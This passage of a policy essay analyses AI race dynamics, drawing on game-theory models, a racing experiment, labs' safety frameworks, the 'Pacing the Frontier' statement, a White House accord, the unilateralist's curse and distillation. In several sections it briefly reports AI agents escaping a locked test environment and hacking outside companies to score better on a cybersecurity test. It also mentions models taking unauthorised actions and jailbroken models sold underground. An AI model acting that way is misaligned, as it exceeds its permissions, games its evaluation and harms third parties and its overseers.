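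Requiring more safety work reduces the risk much less without a limit on speed than with one. If every laboratory uses 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 per cent, the risk falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. The laboratories also put more into capabilities, which cancels out part of the extra safety. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk is about 4 per cent. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House accord of September 2026, which commits companies to safety audits but not to a limit on speed.

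### The suicide region

By contrast, Tan (2026) uses a model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, to argue that even the risk of an enormous shared catastrophe does nothing to restrain the race.

Two players can each deploy AGI. The first to do so, the leader, pays a cost I and gets a system worth V, which is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. The other player, the follower, gets nothing from a safe system in the winner-takes-all version. The expected payoffs are

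Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

Each player wants to lead if the first payoff is larger than the second. The term (1 − π)D appears in both and cancels, so leading is better whenever V is above I/π, regardless of the size of the catastrophe. But the leader expects a gain from deploying only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which rises with D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

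Suppose that π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 200. Players deploy once V passes 12.5, but the leader expects to gain only if V is above 62.5. Between those values, players deploy even though the leader expects to lose. If V is 30, the leader expects to lose 26 and the follower 40, so each would rather be the leader, though both would be better off if nobody deployed. Doubling D to 400 raises the upper end of this range from 62.5 to 112.5 and leaves the lower end at 12.5, so a greater danger widens the range.

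Tan infers that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race merely by convincing people that a larger one was possible. Governments would have to change the payoffs. One way is to make the leader post collateral that it loses if it deploys without a safety certificate. To match the loss to both players, the collateral would have to be 2D, or twice the loss from global ruin, and Tan accepts that nobody could post that much. Another way is to promise the follower a share of a safe system's value. In the example, a 44 per cent share would stop players from deploying before doing so was worthwhile for the two together.

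### Whether slowing down slows the rival

The models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about what happens when one player waits. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of ruin, so the player who waits gives up the prize without becoming any safer. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a rival may hold back in response, so slowing down can reduce the danger.

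Fudenberg and Koh's model gives Tan's result if one firm is certain that an equally capable rival will always race. The rival then advances the frontier at full speed whatever the firm does, so slowing down only costs the firm profit. In the model's intermediate region, this is one of two possible outcomes. Tan treats it as the only one, arguing that the race is already under way and that the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". Tan contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

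The assumption is reasonable for two players who are about to deploy and cannot see or influence each other, but much less so for a race that lasts years. In Tan's own formula for safety, π rises with the time spent on safety research, so the chance of ruin would fall if both players waited. The cancellation works only because Tan compares leading with following at a single moment and leaves out the option of neither player deploying.

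Tan partly accepts the point when discussing monitoring. If a player can confirm that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, it can wait and weigh the risks. But Tan expects this restraint to end when one side comes close to deployment, since the other may rush out an unsafe system rather than lose everything. Monitoring would then have to be combined with a way of sharing the prize.

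The laboratories in Gan's model fall between these cases. Unlike Tan's players, they take into account the danger that their own speed adds, but they choose one speed for the whole takeoff period and cannot make their restraint depend on whether others hold back. Letting them respond to each other might lead to more cooperation than Gan finds, or to faster races if they did not trust each other.

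Firms' beliefs about the danger can matter as much as the danger itself. In the example with cutoffs of 5 and 15 per cent, a firm that put the hazard at 2 per cent would race even if its rival put it at 20 per cent and wanted to pace. Warnings that persuaded only one firm would therefore leave the other racing.

A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry. In Tan's example, suppose it believes that its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. It then expects that deploying first would reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by 0.1 × 200 = 20, which is more than the 10 that deployment costs. It would therefore rather deploy than let its rival deploy, even if AGI had no commercial value. If both developers think this way, a greater fear of catastrophe makes both of them move faster.

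## The race in experiments and in company conduct

The players in these races have so far been imaginary, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a race between real people. Han also worked on the simulation in which careless developers move faster, and the experiment uses the same main numbers.

### A race for a £2 prize

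Pairs of strangers on an online research platform each played a company:

1. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps.
2. Each earned 1 unit of experimental money if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.
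3. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which gives nine rounds on average.
4. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2. Players who finished level split the prize.
5. A winner could then suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Losers faced no such risk.

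Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn a bonus of up to £5. After each round, they saw what their rival had done and how far each had progressed.

The next table shows how often the 338 people in the analysis chose unsafe development from the second round on. The last three columns give a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race, calculated from the rules above.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe round against an always-safe rival |
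|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, there is hardly a collective action problem, because two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones. At the higher maximum risks, two players do far better if both stay safe. But a single unsafe round is enough to take the whole prize from a rival who is always safe, and that round carries only a 10 per cent risk even in the 90 per cent group. The rival then has a reason to catch up, much as the two teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model kept undercutting each other's safety. A winner in the 90 per cent group who was unsafe 56 per cent of the time had about an even chance of losing everything.

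Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more safe choices at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but found no difference. They had also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. People in the 10 per cent group did choose unsafe development more often, but the researchers added that group later, after the first results did not match their model. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the added group, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. After the researchers controlled for nationality and other personal traits, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

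The rival's last move predicted behaviour better. For a player who had just been safe and was roughly level with the rival, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe choice, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. The effect was weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. There, the same move would raise a 50 per cent chance to only about 57 per cent, and the result narrowly misses the usual standard of significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from reckless players who happened to be paired together.

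Evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices, the effect in the paper's title, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen safely, being one step further behind would raise a player's chance of an unsafe choice from, say, 50 per cent to about 57 per cent, but this result was significant only when the analysis controlled for the player's first move. After making an unsafe choice themselves, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely than those behind to make another. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, and they caution against reading the results as cause and effect.

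They also built a computer model in which virtual players copy successful strategies, such as starting unsafe and then repeating the rival's last move. The model reproduces the broad pattern across the three groups, but it fits best when the players barely respond to payoffs and often switch strategy at random, so the fit does little to explain why people behaved as they did.

An experiment played for a few pounds can show that people with no company or country to defend will take risks when coming first pays well, but not how often a developer would. A participant who suffered a setback lost at most a small bonus, while a company could lose its business. Companies also have months to decide, safety staff to consult and ways to talk to each other, though they are competing for a larger prize. One player's recklessness never destroyed the other's earnings, so the experiment also leaves out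 shared catastrophe, which can slow rivals down in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some developers have put in writing how their precautions depend on what rivals do. Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other companies did, although it had warned that it might revise that promise. It dropped the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dated 8 July, as the current version.

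Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, it argues, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. An appendix lists three situations in which it will go further:

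| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
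| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying |

"Highly capable" here means, roughly, able to replace Anthropic's own researchers or to double the pace of AI progress.

One of Anthropic's two promises to delay applies when it has a comfortable lead, and the other applies when everyone in the industry is careful. Neither applies in a close race with one careless competitor, and in the race models, much of the danger arises there. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

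OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction, letting the company relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause is in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, which OpenAI (2026) described in May 2026 as still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. Google DeepMind included a broader condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Whether it adopts the measures described there may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

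A promise to match careful rivals can help in a stag hunt because it gives them a reason to be careful. But if two companies each promise to be careful once the other has proved that it is, neither has to go first. OpenAI's clause has a different weakness, because a company can often argue that its adjustment adds little to a risk someone else has already created, and several companies could argue this in turn. The requirement to announce an adjustment is therefore valuable because it at least lets outsiders see when OpenAI relies on the clause.

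*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow in practice. GovAI also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are reasonable. A company that drops an unconditional promise is honest with its rivals about its incentives, but it also removes one of the few reasons they had to think it would hold back.

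### From "others will not stop" to "Pacing the Frontier"

In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that stopping AI development was unworkable because if one company held back, others would build the technology almost as fast, and if all companies in democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on. The same month, he and Demis Hassabis spoke favourably of a pause that bound everyone. These positions are compatible, because a person can want a joint pause and still think it will not happen.

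By summer the laboratories were asking for help to make a slowdown possible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the change through three disclosures. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June it called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

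A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might advance faster than anyone could understand or control. In their view, society may need "the option to buy time", but competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

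The signatories want the means to slow down but leave open when to use them, which is a narrower request than a call for a pause. An early copy of the statement lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. According to Willison, there were 1,324 by 2 August. A copy of the first day's list, saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signed anonymously.

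Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. In early September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established", and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

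The companies' conduct was more mixed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training while they investigated incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions, but that both were also said to be working on more powerful models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same week as Pachocki's warning, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The pauses show that a laboratory can stop part of its work without an agreement, at least briefly and after an embarrassing failure, but not that it would stay stopped while a rival moved ahead.

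On 3 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree a pacing framework among themselves immediately, without waiting for Washington, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, had made a milder appeal when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, writing that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

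### The White House accord

The first joint commitment to follow was about safeguards, with nothing on speed. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

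1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on what they find.

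The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI, although it says that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense.

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from speeding up. In his model, described in the previous section, better safety work even encourages laboratories to go faster. Suppose that audits made safety research 50 per cent more productive. If the laboratories kept to their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 51 per cent. But each would raise the share of its computing power devoted to capability research from 50 to 78 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 59 per cent, and a third of the gain would be lost. On this reasoning, making the four layers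 compulsory would not slow the race either, since companies could comply with all of them and still race.

Supporters of the accord see it as a way for the industry to govern itself. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that safety and innovation do not conflict, because "safety is how trust is earned". Amodei also signed, but told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

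The best case for the accord is that it addresses the kind of failure that had just happened, in which models broke out of tests and into other companies' systems. Even in Gan's model, safety work lowers the risk by more than the extra speed adds. The accord could also slow development, because repairs take time when an auditor finds a serious fault and the board insists on fixing it. Gan's model leaves out this effect, and he acknowledges that he does not model how well monitoring and oversight work.

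That benefit depends on auditors having unrestricted access and boards being willing to delay a release. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent committee might have acted on those warnings, but the accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores its committee. It also does not require companies to publish their audit results. Publication could have let companies see whether their rivals were being careful, and cooperation in a stag hunt requires that reassurance.

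### A shared problem, a barrier or an excuse

Observers disagree about what the companies are doing. The laboratories say that each would slow down if the others did. *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), a newsletter digest from the AI Daily Brief, collected reactions from critics and sympathisers. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, thought it outrageous that the two leading American laboratories wanted global limits on the whole sector, and other critics saw established companies using government to block newcomers. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, mocked the statement's signatories for begging the government to stop work that they were doing themselves. Among the sympathisers, Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, compared the statement to preparing for a storm that may not come, and Vie McCoy argued that it asked government for something laboratories could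 not do alone.

A refusal to slow down alone cannot settle the matter, because a company caught in a prisoner's dilemma and a company looking for an excuse would both refuse. More useful evidence comes from situations in which they would behave differently:

| Evidence | A real collective action problem | An attempt to shut out competitors | An excuse for not acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proposed rule limits the leaders' own speed | The company supports it, even while ahead | It prefers rules that cost newcomers more | It praises the idea and resists each draft |
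| Rivals slow down and can prove it | It slows down too | It uses the chance to extend its lead | It finds another reason to continue |
| A step would cost it little to take alone | It takes the step | It takes the step and asks the law to impose it on others | It waits for others |

The evidence about Anthropic is mixed on the first test. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory third-party testing for models above a threshold of computing power, and government authority to block dangerous ones. Those rules would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. But the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to congressional offices, which leaked in October, went less far than safety advocates wanted. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and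 that the company promised to revise it.

The draft also left out pacing. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that ideas such as those in Amodei's essay on the subject were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this explanation but considers it a very bad sign that Anthropic offered such a bill as a template at all. Cimino's explanation is plausible for a bill drafted within months of *Pacing the Frontier*, but it will become less plausible with time.

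A weak bill is poor evidence of a plan to shut out competitors, because they could easily comply with it. A limit on the speed of frontier development would bind the leading companies first and give followers time to catch up, so it would not obviously help the leaders either unless it also restricted who could train large models. In its safety policy, Anthropic asks rule makers to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. The suspicion of a plan to shut out competitors is more plausible where Chinese companies are concerned. In July Amodei opposed a ban on open models but called for tighter enforcement of chip export controls and a crackdown on companies that train their models on the outputs of others' models. These two measures could reduce danger, but they would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

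Nobody has yet been able to run the second test, because no leading laboratory has slowed down for long and proved that it did. Anthropic's appendix would make the result easier to interpret, because a company that had strong evidence of its rivals' care and still refused to match it would be breaking a published promise.

The third test counts somewhat against the laboratories. According to The AI Daily Brief, people as senior as the signatories could have proposed a date, draft criteria or a coalition without requiring anyone to fall behind. They could also have opened their progress to an evaluator whose findings rivals would see. Anthropic took a step of this kind in the autumn when it gave METR access to its internal data, though the redactions limited what competitors could learn. Laboratories would find it harder to agree privately on a common speed, because competition law restricts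 agreements between rivals. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns.

The evidence fits a real collective action problem better than a plan to shut out competitors, but it does not rule out that companies are also using the problem as an excuse. The incentives they describe are real, and those same incentives make it convenient for them to say so. People within one company may also have different motives, and many of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* do not decide what their company lobbies for.

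Anthropic will soon have to be more specific. In November Amodei set out principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps by the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In a roadmap published on 19 October, Anthropic promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). A proposal that would have slowed Anthropic itself in 2026, and that outsiders could check, would be hard to dismiss as an excuse.

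## When the least careful actor sets the risk for everyone

Even if the leading American laboratories agreed to slow down, other developers could still build dangerous models, lose them to thieves or release them. The harm can reach other countries in several ways:

| Route | How the harm crosses borders | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The thief can run the model in any country, with nobody monitoring its use | Almost nothing about the stolen copy |
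| Open release | Anyone can download the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards | Withhold later models |
| Sale of access | Customers abroad, or resellers who hide who they are, use the model over the internet | Block accounts or withdraw the model |
| Accident | An AI agent leaves its test environment and attacks other systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 | Shut the agent down, if somebody notices in time |

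A criminal in one country can use a model from a second country to attack a hospital in a third, whose police have no authority over the criminal or the developer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) adds that one motivated person with AI assistance could do what used to take a team of experts, so even a few copies of a model in the wrong hands could matter.

A careless developer with a weak model adds little to the risk. The weakest-link rule, under which the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, applies mainly to developers whose models can do serious damage, a group that grows as capabilities spread.

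### The unilateralist's curse

A larger group is more dangerous even if all its members mean well. Suppose that n developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if anyone released it, and that each has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does so is 14 per cent with three developers and 40 per cent with ten. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named the problem after the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. The problem can arise even when developers are unselfish and not too optimistic on average, because the most optimistic one decides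 for everybody, and in a larger group that developer is likely to be further from the truth.

The formula assumes that developers make mistakes independently, but they read the same research and run similar tests, so they will often make the same mistakes. If ten developers formed five pairs that always judged alike, the chance of a release would fall from 40 to 23 per cent. But companies profit from releasing models, which may bias their judgement, and they face the decision again with each new model. If three developers each judge five models, and every judgement is independent, the chance of at least one mistaken release is 54 per cent.

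Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which asks people in this position to become less willing to act alone. They suggest three ways of following it:

1. **Share information and reasoning before deciding.** This may settle the disagreement, but it can take a long time, and sometimes the information is itself the danger.
2. **Allow for being the most optimistic.** Each actor asks how good the action would look if everyone else had decided against it. In one of the paper's examples, actors' estimates typically miss the true value by about 1, and four actors do best if each goes ahead only when its estimate is above 1, instead of above 0. By the paper's formula, this cuts the chance that somebody takes an action with a true value of −1 from 50 to 9 per cent. An action with a true value of +1 still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time.
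3. **Defer to the group.** Actors can follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would agree. If three developers each have a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

American microbiologists deferred to the group in 1974, when they suspended recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

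Deferring to national law may only shift the problem from developers to countries. If ten countries each decide whether developers may release a certain kind of model, the country with the most favourable view of it is the most likely to allow the release, and the other nine will face the consequences if it does.

The same arithmetic applies when each actor can veto a useful action. If ten states must all ratify a beneficial treaty, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the treaty has a 40 per cent chance of failing. With five states, the number that can veto a Security Council resolution, the chance is 23 per cent. Real vetoes often reflect national interests as well as mistakes. Requiring every state's consent to a release is therefore too restrictive, while letting any one state approve it is too permissive.

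Critics object to the principle on two grounds. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* treats the curse as a problem for naive actors, since those who understand it can correct for it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* appeals to history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissidents and whistleblowers have often done good by acting alone, and that the principle might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones.

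*The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier draft by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), raised another objection, that conformity can strengthen groups that are already powerful, such as a criminal cartel that would otherwise fall apart. This is a serious worry for AI, because a few laboratories that deferred to each other about what to publish could suppress a warning as easily as a dangerous model. The case for deference is strongest when a mistake would be both very harmful and irreversible. Openly releasing a dangerous model meets both conditions, while a mistaken warning usually does much less damage.

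### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that direct AI agents to look for and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. These frameworks were originally meant to help organisations test their own defences. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

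The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of the frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets a customer's software use a company's model, and the resellers sell that access to people who might not get it from the company. An attacker blocked by one supplier can turn to another. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had already described underground markets for "jailbroken" models, which have had their safeguards disabled.

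It is unclear how much of the rise came from open models and how much from resold access. The difference matters for policy because limits on open release would not stop resellers, and better checks on customers would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The tools are easy to detect because they make a lot of "noise" on a network, though later versions may be stealthier. AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but it had not given the typical attacker new methods.

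Many organisations neglect ordinary security practice. The NCSC warned that an attacker can now find a forgotten password or key in minutes, where it might once have gone unnoticed for years. Poor security could go unexploited as long as nobody had time to look for weaknesses, but AI agents can search for them without taking up much of a person's time.

### How long a lead lasts

A developer that keeps a dangerous model private only delays the danger, because others will eventually build something similar. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In a separate comparison going back to 2023, it found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

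These are averages over many abilities, so the gap in a particular dangerous ability may be longer or shorter. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open Chinese model released in late January 2026. The model was competitive with American models released one to two months earlier on structured cybersecurity tasks, but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute has since warned that open models could soon match even the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. Anthropic's caution in restricting Mythos therefore gives defenders some months to prepare, but little protection after that.

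One way to catch up is distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a strong "teacher" model. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters reported this case in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In an earlier review, Reuters found that military researchers had also used distillation (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

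A student model can pick up its teacher's skills without its safeguards. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) summarises this problem as capability being "more portable than control". The teacher's developer may have spent heavily on monitoring users and refusing dangerous requests, but whoever trains the student decides whether to do the same.

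### The dispute over Chinese developers

In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from American models. The agencies alleged that the companies used networks of resellers to evade restrictions, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their strategy.

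Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too. In at least one clear case, the American laboratory Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model, according to Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot had released Kimi openly, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

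There is good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models, since some of their own researchers have described doing it. It is harder to establish how much of their progress this explains. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, naming engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes.

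Several pieces of evidence favour the American view. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which makes it surprising that Chinese models are only months behind. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to a Fudan University memo (2026). Distilled models can also be very good. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) disputes a White House claim that they always fall short of the originals, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Z.AI's GLM 5.1.

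Other evidence suggests that distillation plays a smaller role. Most of the exchanges Anthropic counted came from MiniMax and Moonshot, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged that DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect on its next model. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a start, while the large gains come from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks whose answers a computer can check. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) adds that distillation works badly on long tasks, because the student model is trained on its teacher's actions but gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

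The American agencies also weaken their case by listing GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1, so it could have contributed only to later versions and cannot help explain R1's original success.

Distillation is probably an important shortcut for some Chinese developers and a minor one for others, which affects how much the United States could achieve by slowing down on its own. If American companies stopped releasing stronger models, a developer that depends on the outputs of those models would also slow down, whereas one that relies on its own research would keep going and catch up. American companies can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts, but they cannot stop Chinese developers from doing original research.

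### Do countries loosen rules to attract AI companies?

If AI companies can move to wherever the rules are lightest, governments may weaken their safety rules to compete for them. Blomquist and colleagues warned of this, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits another motive better.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. His administration later promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that such a race could become a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation. The administration said its aim was to stay ahead of China, though most of the leading companies were already in the United States. Rendall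 and colleagues also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so the United States may be loosening its rules to win a race that China has not fully joined.

The European Union comes closer to the feared pattern. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months, partly because businesses complained about the burden and partly because the technical standards were not ready. The proposal did not postpone the Act's obligations for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

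In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco. But complying with that law costs little, so their staying is weak evidence that they would stay if the state made them delay each model by six months.

Moving abroad also gives a company only limited relief from regulation. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who sells a model in the EU, wherever they are based, so a company can escape such rules only by giving up the market. It could still move its research to avoid limits on training or internal use. So far there is more evidence of governments loosening rules to beat a rival country than to attract companies from abroad.

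### When defence makes the weakest link matter less

The spread of capable models also has advantages. Anyone can study an open model and publish what they find, while researchers studying a closed one depend on the access its developer grants. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data to another company. Open models also make it harder for a few companies or governments to control who benefits from AI.

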